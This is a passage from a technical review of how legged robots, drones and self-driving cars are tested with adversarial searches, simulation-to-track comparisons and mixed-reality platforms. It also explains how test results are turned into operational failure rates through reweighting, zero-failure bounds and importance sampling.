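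They also tested the old and repaired controllers on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The original quickly lost its balance, while the repaired one recovered better. This is the study's best evidence of a general improvement, because the disturbances did not come from an adversary. However, the surfaces were somewhat related to the retraining, which used simulated forces on the feet meant to imitate stumbling and slipping.

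The failure of the new adversaries is harder to assess because Shi and colleagues do not report how many they trained or for how long. They say that each training run tends to settle on one way of attacking, and that they had to change the rewards to find others, such as making the robot's body hit its own leg. If they trained only a few new adversaries, another might still have found a weakness.

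Later researchers have made such attacks part of training. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a method for humanoid robots in which the controller and its attacker take turns improving. The researchers then run the controller on real robots without the attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares a newer learned attack with several older ones, again on a simulated ANYmal.

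Shi and colleagues left out attacks on the robot's view of the ground, which consists of 208 height readings, because their method might not handle so many values well. On the defensive side, *PROOF* (2026) provides a fallback for legged robots whose vision has degraded.

### Evolving obstacle layouts

A walking robot can get stuck between two boxes without losing its balance. To find layouts that cause this, Khatiri and colleagues adapted Surrealist, a tool for testing drones presented in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023). The drone version reconstructs a real flight in simulation, then changes the obstacles to make the flight harder. For ANYmal, they skipped the reconstruction and wrote the starting layouts by hand.

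The tests use five scenarios based on advice from ANYbotics. In each, the robot has to walk ten metres, either past two obstacles (boxes in line, offset boxes or cylinders) or through a corridor (straight or L-shaped). An evolutionary search moves, resizes or rotates the obstacles. It scores each layout by how closely the robot passes an obstacle and favours closer passes.

The tool can also move the robot's starting point instead of the obstacles. This is useful for testing a standard doorway, because its width should stay fixed but the robot may approach it from different angles. The drone version of the tool treated the vehicle as a single point. For ANYmal, the researchers had to replace that point with a box the size of the robot, because the robot's side may scrape a wall even when its centre stays clear.

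The search can improve its distance score by narrowing the gap between obstacles, without finding any fault in the software. A robot half a metre wide that walks perfectly through a one-metre gap has only 25 centimetres on each side. Overcautious failures also score poorly, because the robot refuses to enter a wide enough gap and stays well away from the obstacles until time runs out.

Surrealist simulates every new layout in full. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a surrogate model for drones that predicts the clearance. About 42 per cent of the tests chosen with the model were critical, compared with about 10 per cent of those from the constrained random generator that supplied the model's training data. The researchers plan to combine the model with evolutionary search.

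### Comparing two navigation algorithms

Khatiri and colleagues first ran the search against an experimental algorithm, Exp-Nav-A, and generated 429 tests. They then ran the same tests on a newer algorithm, Exp-Nav-B. After that, they restarted the search from the same five layouts, this time against Exp-Nav-B, and generated 422 new tests. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached its goal safely and on time.

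| Starting layout | Exp-Nav-A, tests aimed at A | Exp-Nav-B, tests aimed at A | Exp-Nav-B, tests aimed at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in line | 39.2% | 81.1% | 72.5% |
| Offset boxes | 42.1% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Straight corridor | 37.5% | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| Cylinders | 75.0% | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% | 48.1% | 34.8% |
| All tests | 40.3% | 71.2% | 68.3% |

Most of Exp-Nav-A's failures were safety stops, in which a separate safety function halts the robot because it is about to hit something. Safety stops ended 42.2 per cent of Exp-Nav-A's runs and 7.7 per cent of Exp-Nav-B's on the same tests. If all the other failures were timeouts, the timeout rate rose slightly, from 17.5 per cent with Exp-Nav-A to 21.1 per cent with Exp-Nav-B. The newer algorithm, Exp-Nav-B, was therefore much better at keeping clear of obstacles but no better at finding a way through in time.

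Running both algorithms on the same layouts also helps identify impossible tests. Any layout that Exp-Nav-B completed was passable, so Exp-Nav-A failed at least 31 per cent of the tests even though a way through existed.

But tests chosen to make one algorithm fail make the other look better. Suppose two algorithms each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible layouts, and 20 of these layouts make both fail. If a search collects all 100 layouts on which the first algorithm fails, the second will pass 80 of them and appear far better. Collecting the layouts on which the second algorithm fails would give the opposite result.

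A fairer comparison runs each algorithm on the tests aimed at it. Exp-Nav-A then succeeds in 40.3 per cent of tests and Exp-Nav-B in 68.3 per cent. Most of the advantage remains, so Exp-Nav-B is probably better overall. With the cylinders, however, the success rates are nearly equal, at 75.0 and 76.3 per cent. The comparison is incomplete because Khatiri and colleagues do not report how Exp-Nav-A performed on the tests aimed at Exp-Nav-B.

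With just over 400 tests in each set, chance alone could easily produce the fall from 71.2 to 68.3 per cent, which the paper treats as evidence that the search adapts to each algorithm. The individual layouts are more informative. Exp-Nav-B did worse on the fresh tests in four of the five, where its average fell from about 76 to 62 per cent. In the fifth, the offset boxes, the search aimed at Exp-Nav-B produced easier tests than the one aimed at Exp-Nav-A, which hid much of this decline in the overall figure. A single search can evidently miss difficult layouts, so one search per algorithm is not enough to measure small differences.

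Simulating each layout several times would also help. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a drone study that used Surrealist, the researchers ran every test case nine times. Khatiri and colleagues do not mention repeating simulations for ANYmal.

### Six months at ANYbotics

The company then used the tool for six months on its own navigation software. Engineers generated tests against the current release, looked for its main weaknesses and ran the same tests on four candidates for the next release. The results are confidential, so the only public evidence is a survey of eight engineers.

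All eight respondents rated Surrealist as effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and half found its scenarios harder than their usual handwritten tests. They rated it 4.6 out of 5 for comparing algorithms but only 3.3 for finding the root cause of a known failure. Three said it was significantly more efficient than existing methods, while four considered it about as efficient and valued the automation more than the speed. One said they would not release a new navigation algorithm without testing it with Surrealist.

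The survey's results are favourable, but it was not independent. Two of the study's five authors work at ANYbotics, only three of the eight engineers surveyed had used the tool, and all eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. The survey measures whether engineers like the tool, which matters for adoption, but not how many accidents the tool prevents.

One engineer wrote that they had never seen a failure that Surrealist had not already shown. But field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure that the tool had not anticipated. The team then asked Khatiri to generate simulated tests for these failures, which could help with diagnosis. Surrealist's tests also used simple, stationary shapes, and several engineers wanted moving obstacles, irregular shapes and more realistic sensor noise.

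The greatest risk in this process is that developers fix failures only on the layouts they already know. Rerunning old tests on a new release is a good check that old faults have not returned. But if the team also uses those tests to choose between four candidates, it may pick the one that best handles the previous release's weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues do not describe a new search for failures in the four candidates.

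### Whether repairs hold against a new search

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues used a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to get past another. They trained an adversary that won 87 per cent of the time, then retrained its victim against it, which reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. But new adversaries trained against the retrained victims won at least as often as the original had. The original adversary made its victim fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped their victims.

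Shi and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose. They trained an adversary to topple the robot under its simple controller, but allowed pushes only forwards, backwards and to one side. They then retrained the controller on these pushes. A new adversary that could push in all directions toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing from the side that the retraining had not covered.

Another experiment started with a controller that had never been trained against sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot to the left. Retraining strengthened that side, and a second adversary then toppled it to the right. After retraining against both, the robot resisted pushes from both sides much better. Each repair was narrow, but together they covered most of the original weakness. A real controller may have many more than two weak points, and nobody knows them all in advance.

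Training against several adversaries at once can also help. In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (2020), Tang, Tan and Harada trained a four-legged robot to chase others that tried to escape. The robot trained against a group of opponents caught unfamiliar ones 98 per cent of the time. A robot trained against a single opponent caught them about half as often, because its opponent had always dodged sideways and it had learned only to run fast.

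Evidence from a two-legged robot also suggests that repairs can generalise. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) describes tests that added random noise to the robot's speed commands. Without adversarial training, the success rate fell to 12 per cent at the highest noise level. With it, the robot did significantly better and responded more evenly to pushes from different directions. Since the noise was random, the improvement was not limited to the attacks used in training.

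Retraining had narrower benefits in other experiments. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), controllers performed best when the disturbances in the test matched those in retraining. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) found that, for robots that learn by imitating people, extra demonstrations of one problem, such as distracting objects in the scene, mainly improved performance on that problem and sometimes on related ones. Many of the extra demonstrations were redundant.

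Repairing a controller through adversarial training can also cause new faults. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against the adversary alone, it lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Mixing in normal games reduced the damage, but the normal opponent still won 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 before retraining. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) reports that robots that steer by vision made new kinds of error in the real world after adversarial training. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) still reports that such training gives inconsistent protection.

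One remedy is to repair many different failures together while keeping the controller close to its original form. *RADIUM* (2024) describes a method that does roughly this:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, J(\theta, \phi_i) - J^*\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ are the predicted failures, $J$ is the cost of each under the controller settings $\theta$, and $J^*$ is the threshold above which that cost counts. The last term penalises large changes from the original settings $\theta_0$. If a repair brings nine of ten failures below the threshold, only the tenth adds to the sum, and improving the other nine further does not reduce it. The researchers sampled a range of possible repairs instead of following a single path to the minimum, and found that this variety gave better controllers.

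*FCTS* (2026) describes a related way to train legged robots to climb and jump over obstacles. The program generates new training terrain from the controller's observed failures and mixes in terrain from earlier rounds, so that the robot is less likely to forget what it has learned.

The evidence therefore supports retraining on found failures, as long as developers then test the result on other cases. For ANYmal, they could start a new search from layouts that nobody used during the repair, and give it at least as many runs as the original search. If the original search needed 200 runs to find a failure, finding none in 20 new runs is little evidence that the repair worked. They could also ask someone outside the development team to choose the layouts and keep them secret until the repair is finished.

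## From simulated crashes to a test track

A new search can check whether a repair works, but if it runs in simulation, its results may not hold for the real vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms from missed failures. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not recur in reality, and engineers who pursue it waste time on a flaw in the simulator. In a missed failure, the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality. Missed failures are more dangerous because they create false confidence.

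To count both the failures that simulation misses and those it wrongly predicts, testers have to rerun on a test track scenarios that were safe in simulation as well as scenarios that failed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an early version of Baidu's driving software. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped partway and then walked on. The tests took place at GoMentum Station in California. The team had scanned the test site with lidar and cameras and built a detailed copy of it in a simulator.

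They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which the author can leave some details of a scene to chance. Three conditions varied:

- how long after the car moved off the pedestrian started walking (7 to 15 seconds)
- how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- how long the pedestrian paused (1 to 3 seconds)

The program made every value within a range equally likely, so it defined both the testing space and how often to sample each part. These frequencies were chosen for the test and do not describe how real pedestrians cross roads.

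A tool called VerifAI drew scenarios from this program, ran them in the simulator and gave each a score:

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2.5$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian at time $t$. A negative score means the run was unsafe. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre but its sides are 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could be almost touching the bumper or well over a metre from a door. Some runs scored as unsafe were therefore not close to a collision.

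VerifAI can use earlier scores to choose later tests, but in this study it sampled at random from the three ranges. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios (2 per cent) were unsafe. The study tests whether simulated outcomes recur on a track. Because the sampling was random, it doesn't show whether a guided search would have found the failures faster.

The scores helped the team choose seven scenarios for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Three were marginal (M1 to M3), meaning they were safe but close to failing scenarios in the testing space. The last two (S1 and S2) were robustly safe, with only safe scenarios around them.

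### Staging the scenarios

On the track, a motor and pulley pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. Fremont and colleagues first wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the equipment could not do this, so they redefined the scenario with a time delay. Someone started a countdown when the car started moving and triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended.

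Small timing errors matter in a test like this. If the trigger is half a second late, a dummy moving at one metre per second is half a metre behind its planned position, and a car travelling at five metres per second is 2.5 metres further along its route when the dummy starts.

The setup took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half-day. The results of the 23 reported runs were as follows:

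| Scenario | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

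In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly edged forward while the dummy paused, and finally hit it.

### What the two percentages count

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5 per cent of the unsafe simulated test cases were also unsafe on the track, and that 93.3 per cent of the safe ones were also safe. These are in fact percentages of track runs, and the runs came from only two unsafe scenarios and five safe ones:

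| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe on track | Safe on track | Runs that matched | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 24–91% |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% | 68–99.8% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the study's counts, assuming every run is independent; the study does not report them. The true share of false alarms for scenarios like F1 and F2 could be anywhere from about one in ten to three in four. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because repeated runs of one scenario have a lot in common. If we count scenarios instead of runs, both unsafe scenarios failed at least once on the track, and four of the five safe ones never did.

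The simulation results were still informative about the track results. If the two had been unrelated, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among the eight runs of F1 and F2 would have been only about 0.9 per cent.

The percentages also depend on the 2.5-metre limit. One run of F2 broke it by six centimetres, so with a limit of 2.4 metres, four of the eight runs (50 per cent) would have matched. With a limit of 2.8 metres, one run of S1 would have counted as unsafe, and the match for safe scenarios would have fallen from 93.3 to 86.7 per cent.

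### Why selected scenarios give no general rate

Of the 15 runs that tested safe scenarios, ten used marginal scenarios and five used robustly safe ones. The simulation was right about nine of the ten marginal runs and all five of the others. The team would have reported 90 per cent accuracy if they had staged only the marginal scenarios, and 100 per cent if they had staged only the robustly safe ones. Neither figure would describe the simulator in general, because the result depends on how many of the chosen scenarios lie near a boundary.

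Of the scenarios that were safe in simulation, only M3 failed on the track. The simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in the robustly safe S1, but M3 had unsafe neighbours in the testing space. This fits Mullins's claim that engineers can be more confident in a result the further the scenario lies from a boundary. The support is weak, though, because a single random failure among the 15 runs would occur in a marginal scenario such as M3 two times out of three.

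The unsafe scenarios were also a narrow selection, since F1 and F2 came from the same part of the testing space. Other failures in simulation had long start delays, but the team left them out because they were harder to stage with the track equipment. Those failures might transfer to the track more or less often than F1 and F2.

Even if the simulator rarely passes a scenario that would fail on the track, these missed failures can outnumber the ones it catches, because it passes nearly every scenario. If the two percentages applied to all 1,294 scenarios, about 16 of the 26 that were unsafe in simulation would fail on the track, along with about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe, so the simulator would have missed about five of every six real failures. But the interval for the safe scenarios is so wide that the 85 could be as few as two or as many as 400. Narrowing it would take many more track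 runs of scenarios that the simulator had passed, which a team with one day at the track is least likely to choose.

### Where the simulation went wrong

Fremont and colleagues did a check that was not done at Keyport. They put the actual timings and distances from four of the track runs back into the simulator and ran each set five times. This removes the error caused by the manual trigger, so any remaining difference between simulation and track must have another cause.

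The simulated and real paths had similar shapes, but the simulated car turned more sharply. The researchers suspect that the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope correctly. They also had to move the simulated car's starting point a little, because Apollo would not drive from the real one.

The paths were compared using two measures. Dynamic time warping matches up two paths that run at different speeds and averages the distance between them. This average was 0.9 to 1.4 metres between the real and simulated paths, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres between repeated simulations. The Skorokhod distance records the worst deviation in either position or timing, so a deviation of one metre at a single point counts as 1, as does a constant delay of one second. It was between 5 and 11 for the real and simulated paths. These differences are large, given that F1 broke the safety rule by only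 27 centimetres in simulation.

The repeated simulations differed even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues suggest using this variation to choose track tests, because a scenario that gives nearly the same result every time in simulation is more likely to do so on the track.

The study lists other possible causes of mismatch but doesn't measure how much each contributed. GPS errors can put the real car in a slightly different starting position. The simulator produced fewer lidar points than the real sensor, and its camera images were artificial. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and the simulator, which could change the timing of its decisions. The study doesn't report whether the simulations with corrected timings broke the safety rule, so it is unclear how many of the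 four mismatched verdicts the manual trigger explains.

A scenario can also be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons. The team replayed Apollo's records and formed a hypothesis about the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the software kept switching between giving way and going first. In one, it wrongly expected the pedestrian to walk round the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The team attributed F1's two unsafe runs to different causes, and the study gives no diagnosis for the simulated failure. The collision may therefore have matched the simulated result but had a cause that the simulator did not reproduce.

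Comparing simulated and real runs under matched conditions can also reveal faults in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose a safe speed, about six metres per second, for testing a car in reverse. The researchers then compared the real and simulated measurements and found a problem that the simulated data alone had not revealed. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were physically inconsistent with each other, because a real car leans more when its sideways acceleration is greater.

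### Later reruns on robots, drones and cars

A larger count comes from a small wheeled robot, the LeoRover, which follows a track marked with tape. A neural network steers it from camera images. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, searched for patches of image noise that changed the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. They tried 600 noise patterns in simulation and chose 60 for the real robot, half of which had driven the simulated robot off the track. They ran each pattern once on the robot and twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons:

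| Result in simulation | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

About 95 per cent of the simulated failures recurred on the real robot, but the robot failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so predicting failure at random would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The simulation's predictions of safety were much less reliable, and 47 per cent of them were wrong.

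Some of these missed failures may be due to the difference between the tracks rather than to the simulator. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues used different layouts to see whether the noise patterns worked on both. But because the layouts differed, it is impossible to tell how many failures the simulator would have missed on the same track.

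The choice of patterns affected the result here too. In the sample of 60 patterns, half of which had failed in simulation, the simulation detected 67 per cent of the real failures. In a typical search, about 70 per cent of the patterns failed in simulation. With that proportion and the same error rates, the simulation would have detected about 82 per cent of the real failures.

On a drone, whether simulated failures recurred in the field depended on which part of the simulator they involved. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a search for failures that occur when a small drone switches between flight modes. The researchers tried six of the failures in the field, and four recurred. In one test, the pilot had to step in to save the drone. The two that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that limits where the drone may fly,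 which suggests that the simulator modelled this feature badly. The researchers left out two other failures, one because it depended on the positions of GPS satellites, which they could not easily control, and the other because it might have crashed the drone. As at GoMentum, all the evidence about transfer therefore comes from the failures that were easiest to stage.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to invent dangerous traffic situations and an optimiser to make the surrounding cars more obstructive. They report that tests with a real vehicle and a survey of human drivers confirmed the scenarios were plausible and dangerous. But the method generates only scenarios meant to cause trouble, so testing them reveals little about missed failures.

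Engineers can remove some false alarms before testing on a track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing scenario in three simulators and accepting only the failures that occur in all three. This should filter out false alarms caused by errors in one simulator, but not those caused by errors that all three share. It could also discard a real failure that only one simulator is accurate enough to reproduce, and it would not reveal failures that all three miss.

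Another way to save track time is to look for the scenario in data from real drives. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds moments in labelled recordings that match a failure scenario written in Scenic. Engineers can then run the software on the real sensor data from those moments. This suits tests of perception, but the other road users in a recording can't react to anything the tested software does differently. The method also works only if someone has already recorded the scenario, which is unlikely for the rarest failures.

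### Virtual traffic around a real car

Mixed testing puts a real vehicle on a test site and surrounds it with simulated road users. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a platform, led by Tongji University in Shanghai. Its physical components include 14 self-driving cars, driverless vehicles with soft foam bodies, pedestrian dummies and roadside sensors. The virtual ones include simulated cars, background traffic and cars that people steer from driving simulators.

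In the adversarial tests, an algorithm controls some of the surrounding vehicles and makes them more aggressive when the tested car copes well. If the other vehicle is virtual, a collision causes no damage. In one test at a junction, another vehicle sped up from 9 to 12 kilometres per hour to go first, and the tested car did not give way. In another, the tested car merged without leaving enough room and had a sideswipe collision. The share of moments with less than 2.5 seconds to a collision was 2.64 per cent in ordinary tests and 5.80 per cent in adversarial ones.

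Tests with a real car include its actual steering, braking and tyre grip, so they can expose problems that a simulation misses. One test used three real and three virtual cars at a junction, with software that had worked in simulation. A real car slowed down more gently than it had in simulation, and another car responded with an emergency stop in the middle of the junction.

The behaviour of the virtual road users is still simulated, and it can determine the result of a test. When a safety driver takes over, the platform can continue the drive in simulation to find out whether the software would have coped. In one example, the driver braked to let an oncoming car pass. In the simulated continuation, the tested car went first and the oncoming car slowed down, so Cui and colleagues concluded that the software could have handled the situation. If the oncoming driver had been less willing to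 slow down, the cars might have crashed.

Cui and colleagues also checked the platform against real drives in five traffic situations. The correlation between vehicle movements in the mixed tests and the real drives was at least 0.985 in all five, although the mixed tests showed more oscillation, which they attribute to system delays and simplified models of the surrounding vehicles. But they aligned the movements in time before calculating the correlation, which hides some of the effect of delays. Correlation also ignores constant offsets. If a car always passes half a metre closer to an obstacle in one test than in the other, the correlation can still be perfect, even if only one of the tests ends in a collision. Comparing which drives were judged safe or unsafe in each test would have been more useful, but they do not report this.

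Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did compare verdicts, using a small indoor car and scenarios that they had designed by hand. They tested one driving program that steered by camera and another that used lidar. Besides ordinary simulation, they tried a real car that received only simulated sensor data, and a mixed-reality version that added virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed in the three tests where the results differed:

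| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera program, difficult obstacle layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, difficult obstacle layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator raised false alarms in the first test and missed every failure in the other two, while mixed reality matched the real failure counts each time. The numbers are small, and the virtual objects were less convincing at a distance. With two obstacles 1.6 metres away, the virtual and real outlines overlapped by only 29 per cent. A full-size car would have to detect obstacles much further away.

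Lambertenghi and colleagues also traced the cause of the lidar program's failures. When they bypassed its obstacle detection and gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. VP-AutoTest's cars also receive the positions of virtual vehicles as data. As with the virtual obstacles at Keyport, a test therefore can't show whether the sensors would have detected them. Supplying positions this way would have hidden all of the lidar program's failures on the small car.

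## From failures found to failure rates

The share of runs that fail in a search is not the vehicle's failure rate in operation, even if every simulated failure would recur on the real vehicle. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish debug testing, which aims to find as many faults as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often software will fail in operation. Nearly all the searches described so far are debug tests. In one of them, the search before the Keyport trials, 57 per cent of simulated runs broke a safety rule.

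### Weighting failures by actual use

To turn test results into a failure rate, an engineer has to combine them with the operational profile. If the engineer divides the testing space into regions, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of actual use that falls in region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate within that region. Dong and colleagues apply this formula to software that classifies images, but it also works for whole missions.

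Suppose a UUV meets strong cross-currents on 1 per cent of its missions. It fails on half of those missions and on 0.1 per cent of the others. Its true failure rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.6\%$$

A search that has learned that cross-currents cause trouble might put 60 per cent of its runs there. In 10,000 runs it would find about 3,004 failures, or 30 per cent. To recover the true rate, the engineer weights each run by its region's share of actual use divided by its share of the search:

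| Region | Share of use | Runs | Failures | Weight of each run | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-currents | 1% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.0167 | 50 |
| Everywhere else | 99% | 4,000 | 4 | 2.475 | 9.9 |

The weighted failures add up to about 60 in 10,000 runs, which is 0.6 per cent.

This correction depends on the 1 per cent being right. If the vehicle meets cross-currents on 5 per cent of its missions, its failure rate is about 2.6 per cent, more than four times as high. The same 3,004 failures fit both rates, so someone has to measure the currents where the vehicle will work; more simulations would not show which rate is right. Even if the 1 per cent is right, a search that misses the cross-currents altogether gives an estimate of 0.1 per cent, a sixth of the true rate, and the results would not show the mistake.

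The runs within each region also have to be representative. A search that has found the worst corner of the dangerous region will keep returning to it, and might record 90 per cent failures even though only half of all missions in the region would fail. Reweighting would then give a failure rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.6. To avoid this, the engineer has to know how likely the search was to pick each scenario, which a random sampler with stated probabilities provides but RAPT's ranking of candidates doesn't. The simplest remedy is to reserve some of the runs for random sampling and estimate the failure rate from those alone.

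A search can find more failures and still estimate the failure rate less precisely. In the example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the four failures outside the cross-currents. A search that put 14 per cent of its runs in the cross-currents, instead of 60 per cent, would record failures in about 7 per cent of its runs instead of 30 per cent, but it would estimate the true rate more precisely. The search with 60 per cent would need nearly twice as many runs to be as precise.

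### Runs without a failure

Field trials are usually too small for this kind of calculation, and a good vehicle may not fail in them at all. A clean record still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the vehicle fails with probability $p$ on each run, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

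$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The team could make at most 24 runs at Keyport, for which the limit is about 12 per cent. Even if the vehicle had completed all 24 without a failure, it could still fail on one mission in nine.

To support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, the vehicle would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 24 runs in four days, that would take 500 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 runs. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) use the same formula in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* but ask for 99.99 per cent confidence, which requires 917 runs without a failure for a rate below 1 per cent and 9,206 for a rate below 0.1 per cent.

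The formula assumes that the runs are independent and represent actual use in the proportions of the operational profile. The Keyport runs met neither condition. The team chose the ten scenarios because they lay near performance boundaries, and planned to run each twice. If the second run always repeated the first result, 20 runs would contain only ten independent results, and the limit would rise to 26 per cent. All the runs took place within four days, so they covered only a narrow range of sea conditions.

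Even a proper sample of actual use can easily miss a rare danger. In the cross-current example, a sample of 24 missions from actual use would have a 79 per cent chance of including no cross-currents and an 87 per cent chance of including no failures. A search is much more likely to find the cross-currents.

The vehicle also has to stay the same. If its software changes, the earlier runs tested a different program and, strictly speaking, the count has to start again. Simulation makes 3,000 runs practical, but the limit then applies to the simulated vehicle. In the track tests at GoMentum, simulation had predicted that only 15 of the runs would be safe, and one of those was unsafe, so the tests can't support a claim that a simulated rate of 0.1 per cent holds for a real car.

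### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual scenarios instead of whole regions. The program deliberately draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

Here $I(x_j)$ is 1 if scenario $x_j$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of the scenario in actual use, and $q$ is the probability that the program draws it. Over many repetitions the average estimate is correct, as long as the program has some chance of drawing every scenario in which the vehicle can fail.

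A single estimate can still be far off. If the program draws a scenario a thousand times less often than it occurs in use, one failure in that scenario counts as a thousand. The problem gets worse when conditions change during a run, because the weights for each time step multiply. If the disturbance at each of 100 steps is only 10 per cent more likely in use than in the test, the run has a weight of about 13,800. The method therefore works best when the program samples failures in roughly the way they would occur in use.

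Adaptive stress testing addresses a narrower question, namely which failure is the most likely. The algorithm chooses a disturbance at every time step and earns a reward for making the vehicle fail, but pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances. In its basic form it looks for

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Suppose the current changes at random from one step to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The vehicle hits an obstacle if it meets either one change of 0.4 metres per second or four of 0.15. The penalty for each change is half the square of its size in standard deviations. The single large change has a penalty of 8 and the four moderate ones have a total penalty of 4.5, which makes the second sequence about 33 times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would return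 the moderate changes, whereas a search for the worst moment might return the large one. An engineer deciding what to repair first would probably choose the more likely failure.

However, the likelihood of one sequence is not a failure rate. Thousands of other sequences may also end in failure, and their combined probability can be higher than that of the most likely one.

These methods also need more information about the environment than falsification does. For falsification, an engineer only has to give a range of current speeds. Adaptive stress testing also needs the relative likelihood of each speed and whether one value affects the next. Real currents tend to persist, so four changes in the same direction may be more likely than a model with independent steps suggests. Importance sampling needs the same information, and any error in it directly affects the estimated failure rate. At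 Keyport the actual currents barely matched the tidal files, so a failure rate calculated from those files would not have applied to the conditions there.

When the probabilities are largely a guess, engineers can at least calculate the failure rate under several plausible profiles. If the rate stays acceptable under all of them, the exact profile matters less.

### The risk of losing Autosub3 under the ice

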